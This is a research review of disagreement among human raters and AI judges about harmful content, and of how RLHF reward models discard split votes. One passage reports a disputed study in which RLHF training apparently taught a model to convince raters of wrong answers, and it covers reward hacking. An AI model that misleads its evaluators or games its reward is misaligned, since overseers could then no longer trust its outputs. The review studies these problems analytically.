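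Some of the paper's most striking results are based on very few people. It estimates that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content. But the study had only ten Indigenous raters across all education levels, and the 95% interval, 0.79 to 15.71, is wide enough to include no difference. The paper's findings on age are also inconsistent. One passage links each older generation to 35% fewer "safe" ratings, while the discussion says younger raters are more likely to choose "unsafe".

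### PluriHarms: requests between harmless and harmful

Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to concentrate on requests that would divide people, whereas DICES used whatever conversations people had produced. They took 5,692 existing prompts and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from fully benign to plainly harmful. For example, the mildest prompt about locks is a question about how a pin tumbler lock works, the middle one is about opening a basic lock with everyday items, and the most harmful is a request for steps to pick a house lock quickly, quietly and without a trace. An algorithm then selected 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts that covered many kinds of harm, with about two thirds from the three middle levels.

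The same 100 people, all in the United States, then rated all 150 prompts. They were asked to imagine that the AI gave a helpful and accurate response. Because every PluriHarms rater saw the same prompts, differences between two raters cannot come from one of them having seen worse ones. This is an advantage over the larger part of DICES, where each rater saw only some of the conversations.

Raters nearly agreed at the extremes. Three unambiguously harmful check prompts, including one about destroying skyscrapers with a car bomb, averaged 92 out of 100. Three harmless ones, including one about tailoring a résumé, averaged 7. Raters disagreed most in the middle-to-high range, at levels 0.4 to 0.8 on the 0-to-1 scale the language model had used to write the prompts.

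Some of this peak results from arithmetic. If a prompt averages 92, most raters must have scored it near the top, and its variance cannot exceed 92 × 8 = 736. The variance of a prompt that averages 50 can reach 2,500. The scale therefore forces agreement at both ends, but it does not force disagreement in the middle, since 100 raters could all have given a borderline request about 50. They did not, so a middling average often combines scores from people who see little harm and people who see a great deal.

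### How little rater traits explain

Li and colleagues recorded ten demographic facts about each rater and measured their values, empathy, moral outlook and familiarity with AI. People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often gave higher harm scores, while those who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. Together these traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included interactions between traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved child harm, self-harm or crime, explained 27.3%.

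The variance in these figures includes all the differences among the 15,000 ratings, and much of it exists because the prompts range from mild to severe. A feature such as child harm raises nearly everyone's score, which helps explain why one prompt gets a higher average than another. Its average effect cannot explain why two people rate the same prompt differently, because both see the same feature. The figures therefore don't show that content drives disagreement about twelve times as strongly as demographics do.

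A fairer estimate of how much traits explain would count only the variance among people rating the same prompt. Prompt features account for 27% of the total variance, which leaves at most 73% for disagreement among those people. Traits therefore explain at least 3% of that disagreement, and at least 9% in combination. Li and colleagues write that most of the variation arises at the prompt level. If half of the variation did, traits would explain about 5% of the disagreement, and about 14% in combination.

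Even these adjusted shares leave the great majority of disagreement unexplained. They may also be too high, since the analysis fitted 24 trait terms to only 100 people. It adjusted for each prompt but not for each rater. It therefore treated one person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about the effects of that person's education or politics, which makes weak effects look more certain than they are.

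Demographic groups differ on average, and they differ a great deal on a few items, such as the lynching conversation. But a rater's age, gender and politics are poor predictors of their vote on a typical request, so the claim that demographics drive disagreement is too strong as a general statement. A demographically balanced panel can stop one group's outlook from deciding every label, but it is no substitute for measuring how far people disagree on each item.

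A person's own past ratings predict their other ratings better than the group's average ratings do. Li and colleagues had language models predict a rater's scores for 50 prompts, with or without example scores for 100 other prompts. With no examples, GPT-4.1 was off by an average of 26 points out of 100. With the group's average ratings as examples, it was off by 25, and with the person's own ratings, by 20. GPT-5 did no better. WildGuard, a model built to detect unsafe prompts, was off by 40 points when it gave a yes-or-no verdict, slightly worse than random guessing, which was off by 39.

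The gain from personal examples suggests that raters differ in lasting ways that demographic categories miss, but these differences may not all concern values. A model given examples from someone who rarely scores above 60 can lower its predictions without learning what that person objects to. Some of the remaining error probably comes from the inconsistent raters that Ghafouri and colleagues found in the same data.

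### DIVE: images and group differences

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) extended this work to images with DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 pairs, each made up of a prompt and the image an AI generated from it. The team recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, each defined by a combination of age, gender and ethnicity, such as Gen Z Black women. Each rater judged about 50 pairs, scoring how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

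Agreement in DIVE was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24, but the team had deliberately chosen divisive images. Every pair already had six labels, one from the person who had submitted it as unsafe and five from raters trained in safety policy. The team took pairs with a 3–3 split first, then added pairs with less even splits until it had enough of each type. DIVE therefore shows how people disagree about difficult images, but it can't be used to estimate how common those images are.

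The average differences between groups were small. When a woman and a man scored an image for harm to themselves, the woman's score was higher with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. For a Black and a White rater, the figure was 0.57. For the youngest and oldest raters, it was 0.503, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. These probabilities fell to 0.52, 0.53 and 0.502 when people estimated the harm to others. A developer who asks only whether content would offend people in general will therefore see smaller differences between groups.

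Another way to look for group views is to divide the agreement within a group by its agreement with everyone else. A value of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. In the smaller part of DICES, *GRASP* (2023) reports ratios of 1.05 for millennials, 1.07 for men, 1.14 for Latine raters and 1.26 for White men. In DIVE, the ratio was 1.12 for Black raters and 1.39 for Black raters of Gen Z. Narrower groups can thus share more of an outlook than broad ones. But most groups in DIVE showed no reliable cohesion after correcting for the number of comparisons, and members of a group that scores above 1 can still disagree often.

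Small average differences can still change decisions. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters from one group and compared their verdicts with those of five raters from outside it. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters were each likely to flag for bias 24 to 28 images that the other panel passed, or about 5% to 6% of the 450 images in the bias category. A difference of that size would matter to a company that reviews millions of images, though the share would probably be lower in a collection not selected for disagreement.

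Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, found that groups rated text differently too. Their 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany gave 27,375 ratings, and men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Like the gaps in DIVE, this is a difference between averages, so men could still disagree a great deal among themselves, and so could women.

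### Expert raters

If disagreement came from ignorance, experts should disagree less. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* tested this by having three certified psychiatrists score 360 answers that four language models had given to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice examples. They then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including the severity of possible harm, empathy, and whether the answer was clear about the limits of an AI.

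The main measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the criteria, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. Like kappa, it falls when the items are very similar, so it can make disagreement look worse than it is. On average, scores were about half a point away from the three raters' mean.

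The disagreement was mostly in one direction. One psychiatrist, Rater A, gave a higher score than Rater C in 52% of comparisons, a lower score in 15%, and the same score in the rest. The gap was widest on the criterion about an AI's limits, where Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Rater A gave 170 answers a 4 on this criterion, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2.

Interviews with the raters showed why. Rater C gave a high score only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Each applied their own standard consistently, so more care or attention would not have made them agree. The paper calls this an irreducible conflict of values. That slightly overstates the problem, since a rubric could settle whether a reminder is required, even if the raters still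 disagreed about the rule.

The paper also presents Rater C as consistent across criteria, seeing both more danger and less therapeutic value than the others. This claim is harder to accept because the methods section describes 5 as the best score on every criterion, while the results section treats a high harm score as meaning more harm. Rater C gave the highest harm scores, which under the first description would make Rater C the least worried about danger. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so the study couldn't measure how often they would repeat their own scores.

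For *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), people with disabilities and specialists in finding AI failures developed 12 categories of disability harm and 175 prompts. Many of the prompts are everyday questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. An answer that recommends touching the hot pan would be dangerous. Three language models answered each prompt, and two of four raters with lived experience of disability judged whether each of the 525 answers was harmful.

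The raters disagreed on 143 of the 525 answers (27.2%), and the average kappa was 0.31. Kim and colleagues did some of the rating themselves, so unfamiliarity with the categories cannot explain every dispute. Raters tended to give the highest harm ratings to prompts in the categories closest to their own disability. Experience of a harm may help people recognise it, but people with that experience still have different thresholds for what counts as harmful.

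These studies show that people with relevant training or lived experience can still disagree substantially about harm, though four disabled people and three psychiatrists are too few to represent either group. If a split vote is sent to a single expert, the decision may depend on which expert is chosen.

### Where people nearly agree and where they do not

Several datasets report agreement separately for each kind of harm. *IndicSafe* (2026) adds evidence from South Asian languages. People checked a sample of safety labels that an AI model had assigned, so the figures measure agreement between people and the model, and a low figure may reflect the model's errors.

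| Source | What was judged | More agreement | Less agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Requests to an AI | Everyday requests and plain requests for help with serious violence | Requests at middle-to-high harm levels |
| Kim and colleagues | Answers about disability | Physical harm; stereotyping | Pity (kappa 0.09); ignoring a relevant disability (0.18) |
| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | Answers about mental health | ADHD; distorted body image | Hallucinations; suicidal thoughts |
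| *IndicSafe* | Safety in South Asian languages | Harmful instructions (kappa 0.71); health misinformation (0.70) | Ambiguous prompts (0.56); conspiracy theories and other misinformation (0.59) |

People tend to agree when the harm is physical and direct. They agree less when the harm depends on what words mean to a particular group. For example, an expression of pity may comfort one disabled reader and demean another. DIVE fits this pattern. Among the images that its diverse raters considered harmful, its policy-trained raters and two automated classifiers missed many more of those involving bias than of those involving explicit content. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap because it used the higher of each diverse rater's two harm scores.

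The mental health study is an exception to this pattern. Suicide is as tangible a harm as any, yet it was among the subjects the psychiatrists disagreed about most. This is probably because they were judging replies, and clinicians who agree that a suicidal user is in danger can still disagree about how directive the reply should be. A list of dangerous topics would therefore not identify the answers that divide people. The difference between subjects was also modest, with scores on average 0.60 points from the mean for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD. In the paper's abstract, suicide and self-harm rank highest for disagreement, but in its table hallucinations rank slightly higher.

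These figures can't be used to rank subjects across datasets, because kappa also depends on the mix of items. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55, well above the 0.31 in DisaBench, even though its prompts were chosen because a strong safety classifier had misclassified them.

### From contested ratings to harm in use

Together, these datasets strongly suggest that disagreement about harm follows patterns and isn't just random noise. Raters disagree more about some kinds of content than others, and individual raters have consistent leanings. Demographic groups also differ, though usually less than people within each group do. Disagreement needs such patterns to work as a safety signal, because random votes would carry no information about an item. But the patterns alone don't show that disagreement indicates danger.

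DisaBench comes closest to testing that. A fifth rater decided the 143 disputed answers and judged 57 of them (40%) harmful. Of the 382 answers on which the first two raters agreed, 17.5% were labelled harmful, so a disputed answer was more than twice as likely to get that label. Sending the disputes to another person was clearly worthwhile for finding harmful answers.

The comparison favours disagreement as a signal, however, because every disputed answer already had one vote for "harmful", whereas most of the agreed ones had none. Disputed answers would fall between unanimous "safe" and unanimous "harmful" even if disagreement added no information beyond the vote count. The result also depends on one adjudicator, who had expertise in finding AI failures but no lived experience of disability. Kim and colleagues report that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose experience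 matched the category.

Ratings of prompts are an even less direct measure of real harm, because harm also depends on the model's answer. In DisaBench, the severity that raters assigned to a prompt explained only about 1% of the variation in whether a model answered it harmfully. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 prompts with their answers and classed 3.66% of the answers as harmful. Most of the disagreement among its raters concerned malicious prompts that received safe answers. PluriHarms asked people to imagine that the AI complied, so a contested prompt in that dataset may lead to no harm if the model refuses.

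*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that keeping raters' disagreement and consulting affected communities brings tests closer to the harms people experience. It supports this with the group differences that Ali and colleagues found. Those differences show that a single label can favour one group's view of harm, but not which answers hurt anyone.

None of these datasets record what happened to users after they received an answer. One of the psychiatrists pointed out that a reassuring reply might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years, which no rating of the text could reveal. The data cannot show that contested items cause more harm in use than items on which raters agree. Testing that would require outcome records for both kinds of answer, including answers every rater approved.

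## What a unanimous vote can miss

A warning based on split votes misses any bad answer that all the raters approve. Many other people might object to the answer, or it might be dangerous in a way none of the raters noticed. These false negatives have several causes, and hiring more raters removes only some of them.

### Small panels

Suppose a share *q* of people would object to an answer. If a developer picks *n* raters at random, the probability that none of them objects is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If 20% of people would object, a panel of three has about a 51% chance (0.8³) of missing the objection.

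| Share of people who would object | Chance that 3 raters miss it | Chance that 5 raters miss it | Raters needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 299 |

The formula also shows how much opposition a unanimous vote can miss. If 63% of people would object to an answer, three random raters would still all approve it one time in 20. The chance of unanimous approval is the same with five raters if 45% of people would object, and with 100 raters if 3% would.

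These numbers hold only if people who object do so every time, but many raters change their answers when they see an item again. If 20% of people would object but each does so only 80% of the time, three raters miss the objection in 59% of cases, and the developer needs 18 raters instead of 14.

Larger panels also produce more false alarms. If each rater mistakenly marks a harmless answer as unsafe 2% of the time, a panel of three will produce at least one false alarm on 6% of harmless answers, a panel of 14 on 25%, and a panel of 59 on 70%. A developer with a large panel therefore can't treat every lone dissent as a warning, and has to set a minimum share of objectors or ask the dissenters to check their votes.

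### More raters or more items

Every extra rating of one answer uses money that could pay for a rating of another. Suppose 20% of people would object to each answer in a large collection, and the developer can afford 3,000 ratings. Panels of three can cover 1,000 answers, and about 480 of the panels will split. Panels of 14 can cover only 214 answers, and about 205 of the panels will split. The small panels find more than twice as many contested cases, but they also pass about 510 answers unanimously, compared with about 9 for the large panels. Small panels are therefore better for collecting many examples of contested cases, while large panels are better for deciding whether a particular answer is acceptable.

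Most research on this trade-off concerns a different task, reliably telling which of two models better matches human ratings. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated this comparison with data modelled on DICES and other datasets. One simulated model gave responses with the same probabilities as the human raters, and the other gave slightly distorted responses. The researchers varied the number of items and the number of ratings per item to see when a statistical test could tell the models apart.

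The best way to divide the ratings budget depended on what the test compared. In the DICES simulation, comparing how well the models matched the majority vote took 1,000 ratings, ideally one per item. Comparing them on the full spread of votes took only 500, with 80 per item. That is about six conversations, which may be enough to separate two simulated models but could not cover the many kinds of harm a real safety test must include.

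Korn and Welty (2026) advise developers in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that as many as 100 ratings per item can make results more reproducible on a fixed budget.

For narrower goals, other researchers recommend collecting only one rating per item and rating more items. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that the best way to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers is to buy one label each for as many items as possible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports more stable results from one rating per item than from two ratings on half as many items. This advice is compatible with collecting several ratings per item for safety, because a safety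 signal depends on how large the minority was on each item, while a developer can compare accuracy without knowing that.

The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* treat the ratings of different items as unrelated. In practice, one strict or lenient person rates many items, so the data are less informative than the number of ratings suggests. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by tracking each rater across items. For one measure of the spread of votes in DICES, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. For a set of social media comments labelled in batches, the number of ratings needed to compare accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

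A developer who cannot afford a large panel for every item could use small panels and then send a random sample of the unanimous items to a large one. If only the split items went to a large panel, objections that a small panel missed entirely would never be found. With 3,000 ratings, the developer could have 30 more people judge each of 100 unanimous items. The results would show how often a unanimous small panel misses a sizeable minority who object, but not which of the unsampled items have this problem.

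### People missing from the pool

The formula works only if the developer draws raters at random from everyone whose view matters. If a group is absent from the pool, none of its members can object, however many raters the developer hires.

In DICES, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters rated the "lynching tree" conversation "unsafe". At those rates, a panel of three White raters would cast no "unsafe" votes 26% of the time, compared with 3% for a panel of three Black raters.

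Aroyo and colleagues cite research in which African American and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different toxicity ratings from raters in neither group. They also cite work showing that bias against African American English can pass from human labels into hate-speech detectors. Raters from outside a group can therefore all mislabel its ordinary speech as harmful, so a unanimous "unsafe" vote can also be wrong.

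Panels drawn from a pool that mirrors the population can still leave out small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population, 90% of five-person panels will have no member from it. Recruiting equal numbers from each group, as the DICES team tried to do, gives small groups more weight. But it helps only the groups that the developer thought to list, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that their own categories simplify the population. A unanimous vote by raters from one country would also be weak evidence of how people elsewhere would react.

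### Mistakes that raters share

A large and representative panel can still be unanimously wrong if its members make the same mistake. Suppose each rater misses 30% of dangerous flaws. If their misses are independent, a panel of three will miss only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the flaws. Now suppose none of the raters can spot 20% of the flaws, perhaps because spotting them requires medical training, and each rater independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each rater still misses 30% in total, but a panel of three now misses just over 20%, and a panel of 100 would also miss 20%.

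RLHF could make shared mistakes more common because it rewards answers that raters approve of, whether those answers are correct or merely convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People typically had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions, or the computer programs it wrote, were correct. The team reported that RLHF made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs.

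Later work casts doubt on these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs. In their view, the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. When they reran one of the experiments with corrections, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. The mechanism remains plausible, but the original percentages are not a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

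*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people got advice from either an AI or another person. Human advisers were clearly more persuasive when they were right than when they were wrong, but this difference was less clear for the AI. Having been helpful in earlier rounds made the AI more persuasive, but not the human advisers. The AI's messages were also about four times as long. The experiment measured individual persuasion, did not use rating panels and did not test whether RLHF caused the results. Still, it suggests one way a whole panel could make the same mistake, since raters who have all had good experiences with an assistant may all trust it when it is wrong.

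More raters of the same kind would not help with errors that a unanimous vote misses. A developer would need raters with different knowledge, more time for each item, or a check that does not depend on opinion, such as running a program to see whether it works.

### AI judges in place of people

Language models can rate answers far more cheaply than people can, so a developer might replace a large human panel with a panel of models. This preserves the safety signal only if the models disagree about the same items as people do. The usual check on AI judges doesn't test this. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that evaluators generally merge several human ratings into one label and measure how often the AI judge matches it, even where more than one rating is reasonable.

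The best evidence that models and people disagree on the same items comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used classification tasks from 14 published studies, such as deciding whether a text concerns fiscal policy. The three researchers and 13 language models each labelled 100 texts per study, following the same written rules. The researchers measured disagreement among the models as twice the variance of their votes, which is 0 when all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

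In the seven studies where the three people agreed most, the models' average disagreement was 0.075 on texts that the people labelled unanimously and 0.250 on texts that split them. The other seven studies had similar averages of 0.085 and 0.239. Similarly, 165 crowd workers disagreed more about texts that had divided the models. But an 11–2 vote among 13 models scores 0.26, so the models often leaned heavily one way on texts that divided people.

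Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a much weaker connection. Nine models from seven families judged how the sentences in a pair relate, using pairs that 100 people had already labelled. Across 1,000 items, the correlation between the spread of the models' votes and the spread of the human votes was only 0.30. This is consistent with the political science results, since models can disagree more on average where people do and still miss many individual cases of human disagreement.

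The models also made many of the same errors. Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. Adding more similar judges could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Choosing models from different companies helped little, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

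The nine models were unanimous on 319 items, and on 9.1% of those they contradicted the majority of the 100 people. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about 0.02%. By the same formula, ten human votes were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. That comparison favours people, because the human majority defined the correct answer. Kohli also drew the human votes at random from the pooled labels for each item, which hides any tendency of particular raters to err together. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

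*JudgeProfile* suggests that splits among AI judges often have little to do with danger. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs. On 23% of the pairs, at least a third of the models that made a choice picked the less popular answer. The models also compared the answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and harmfulness. When two models preferred different answers, they still agreed 91.5% of the time about which answer was more harmful. They tended to disagree about how much each quality should count. In one case, 19 models split 8–11 over two home workout plans, though all 19 found the same plan more specific.

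That agreement figure excludes comparisons in which a model's judgment changed when the order of the answers was reversed. Across all qualities, agreement between models that preferred different answers was 85.9% with this filter and 69.5% without it.

Cao and colleagues also asked seven people to judge 21 of the pairs that had divided the models. Two people agreed on the better answer 57.6% of the time, so these pairs divided people too. But the researchers chose the pairs by hand to make the differences easy to inspect, and included only two other pairs for comparison. The study is too small and selective to show whether models and people generally split over the same items.

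A single model's uncertainty might replace a panel's disagreement. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compares how strongly a model favours one label with how much human raters agree. In BABE, a dataset about bias in news, human agreement rose with the model's certainty for two models, but the link was weaker and less regular for a third. A developer would have to test the link for each model and task.

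Disagreement among AI judges can help choose which items people should look at. Nakamura and colleagues recommend this use, but they also have people check a random sample. They use the results to correct the models' estimate of how many texts are ambiguous. Without the random sample, nobody would discover the cases where people disagree but the models agree.

### Why agreement cannot certify safety

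A unanimous vote is still some evidence that an answer is safe. Suppose one answer in ten would draw objections from 20% of people, and nobody would object to the rest. Once three random raters have approved an answer, the chance that it is one of the objectionable ones falls from 10% to 5.4%. After 14 approvals it falls to 0.5%. But this calculation covers only objections that people in the pool would recognize and report. More approvals from the same pool don't reduce the risk from missing groups or from dangers that no rater can see.

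A unanimous vote therefore cannot guarantee that an item is safe. A developer can add a review when raters disagree, but should not treat unanimity as a reason to skip a specialist check or test.

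## What RLHF does with split votes

Developers who use RLHF usually discard most of the disagreement among raters, although the mathematics does not require this. They can lose this information at any of five stages.

| Stage | Common practice | What survives of a split vote |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting votes | Ask one rater per pair | Nothing for that pair |
| Cleaning the data | Drop pairs with high disagreement | Nothing |
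| Labelling | Keep the majority's choice | Which side won |
| Training the reward model | Give each answer one score | At best, a narrower gap between two scores |
| Training the language model | Favour answers with higher scores | Often only the winning answer |

When each pair of answers gets only one vote, disagreement between raters shows up only across different pairs. For example, one rater may reject an answer about picking locks while another accepts a similar answer to a similar request. A reward model trained on both votes learns something in between, but the data doesn't show which requests people would dispute. There are no good public figures on how many commercial datasets rely on single votes.

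Filtering goes further by removing pairs the developer already knows to be divisive. The original HelpSteer2 release kept about 10,000 of the 12,000 pairs. The reward model still has to score divisive answers when the language model later produces them, so it has to extrapolate from pairs on which raters agreed.

Developers who collect several votes on a pair and keep it usually label it with the majority's choice, which Zhang and colleagues describe as standard practice.

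### From vote shares to score margins

Most reward models learn from these labels through the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then:

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Only the margin between the scores matters. Solving for it gives:

*a* − *b* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of raters who prefer A. A 60/40 vote implies a margin of ln(1.5), or 0.41, and a 95/5 vote implies one of ln(19), or 2.94. The formula can therefore distinguish a narrow majority from a large one.

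Majority labels remove that difference before training starts. Both pairs are labeled "A is better", which the formula treats as a vote of 100 to 0, and only an infinite margin fits such a vote. In practice, the margins stay finite because training ends and other pairs limit the scores, but the labels don't train the model to leave a smaller margin for the closer vote.

Each training step changes the margin in proportion to the label minus the model's current prediction. Suppose the margin on the 60/40 pair is 0.41, which corresponds to a prediction of 60%. A soft label of 0.6 gives a difference of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the margin stays where it is, while a majority label of 1 gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the margin keeps growing. Training on each vote as a separate example has the same effect as using the soft label.

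Even if the margin between two answers' scores is correct, the last stage of training may exaggerate the majority's preference. Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting too far from its starting point. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give A or B, and A's score is 0.41 higher. If β is 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching the vote. With a weaker penalty, where β is 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time.

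### Indifference and opposed camps look the same

Soft labels preserve the vote share but not the reasons behind it. Suppose raters split 60/40 on each of two invented pairs. The first compares two summaries of a film. Nobody cares much, and each rater leans slightly towards A. The second compares two answers about sleeping pills. For 60% of raters, A is slightly more convenient, a benefit of 1 point. The other 40% consider A dangerous and put the harm at 10 points. The average value of choosing A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so A is the worse answer by that measure. The reward model learns a margin of 0.41 for A in both cases.

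A developer who treated every small margin as a safety warning would flag both the pills and the film, though only the pills deserve a second look.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover the average value of answers from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 points, including it gains users 3.2 points on average. The votes still go 80/20 against it, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that include it.

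Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Their theorem shows only that a score learned from comparisons should not be treated as a measure of average benefit.

Some datasets record how strong each preference was, which could help separate the two cases. Zhang and colleagues found that in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it, so those raters were not indifferent. A majority label discards both the split and the strength of the preferences.

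### Pooled votes and the Borda count

Raters may rank the possible answers to a prompt differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on the pooled votes ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited votes, the same number of comparisons for every pair of answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

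An example shows how this differs from majority rule. Five raters compare three answers to the question about disciplining a pet. One answer lists physical methods, one explains gentler training, and one refuses. Three raters rank the list first, gentler training second and the refusal last. The other two rank gentler training first, the refusal second and the list last.

| Answer | Preferred to the list by | Preferred to gentler training by | Preferred to the refusal by | Borda count |
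|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of methods | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentler training | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

When the developer trains on all the votes, the answer about gentler training gets the highest score, because everyone finds it at least tolerable. If the developer first converts each comparison into a majority label, the answer listing methods wins both of its comparisons and gets the highest score instead. Merging the votes therefore changes which answer the language model will learn to give, as well as the size of the margins.

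The Borda count also has weaknesses, because its winner can depend on which other answers the developer happened to generate. Suppose the developer replaces the refusal with a carelessly written list of physical methods, which every rater considers slightly worse than the original list. The original list now has a count of 80%, because every rater prefers it to the careless version, while gentler training falls to 40%. The original list now wins, even though no rater has changed their mind about it or about gentler training.

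Raters can also exploit the rule. In the original example, the three who favour the list could falsely claim to prefer the refusal to gentler training. Gentler training would then fall to 40%, and the list would win with 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a simulation. The options were numbers from 0 to 1, and each option below 0.8 was worth its own number. The rest were worth twice their number half the time and nothing the other half, depending on a factor hidden from the model, so on average they were still the most valuable. The Borda count ranks them near the middle, because they beat almost every other option when their value is doubled and almost none when it is zero. The trained model's scores closely followed the Borda count. Real reward models have far less data per answer and have to generalise across prompts, so the theorem describes a tendency in them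 rather than their exact behaviour.

The hidden factor can also be the instruction raters were given. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset mixes comparisons where raters chose the more helpful answer with comparisons where they chose the more harmless one. A reward model trained on the mixture isn't given the instruction behind each comparison, so it treats the two criteria like two groups of voters. The same team links this mixture to some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers.

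### Reward models and AI judges on split pairs

In theory, a reward model can learn smaller score gaps for pairs with close votes. To test whether this happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either majority labels or every individual vote. They then compared score gaps on 500 new pairs from each dataset. If the models reflected disagreement, the gaps on split pairs would be about as small as those on pairs that raters called ties.

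One reward model was trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated 1-to-5 ratings. The average gap between its scores for two answers was 1.57 when raters agreed on the better answer and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. On split pairs the gap was 1.22, about halfway between. On pairs with significant preferences in both directions it was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreed wins. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models treat split pairs much like agreed ones, though for this model the conclusion fits these pairs better than split pairs in general.

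Training on every vote made the models less decisive in general. For the Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref, the average predicted probability for the preferred answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. The size of the models' score gap was still no better than chance at detecting split pairs. To detect them, a model has to learn from the text which new pairs will divide people, in addition to having the votes on past pairs.

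AI judges also often pick a winner when human raters are split. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model a widely used judging prompt and measured how often it picked a winner. On MultiPref, it did so for 73.1% of pairs where raters agreed on a winner, 73.8% of pairs where they were split and 42.6% of pairs where they agreed on a tie. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6%, 57.3% and 51.9%.

The judge also tended to favour the same kind of answer. Among MultiPref pairs that divided raters and had prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, it chose the answer that complied over the one that refused in 68% of cases and chose the refusal in 18%. When both answers refused, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while those that just stated an inability to help won 22%.

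The team found a stronger bias in WildBench, a test that uses an AI judge to compare models on real users' requests. They checked by hand the 50 prompts most likely to divide people. In 21 of these, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. Another eight prompts were unclear. In six of those, one model asked the user what they meant, and the judge preferred the other model's answer five times.

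A developer who chose between models by such a test would penalise refusing and asking for clarification, two of the main ways to be cautious about a contested request. The evidence is limited, however, because a reward model predicted which prompts were divisive and no panel of people confirmed its predictions. The team also did not establish whether the 21 answers that complied were harmful, and some of the refusals may have been needless.

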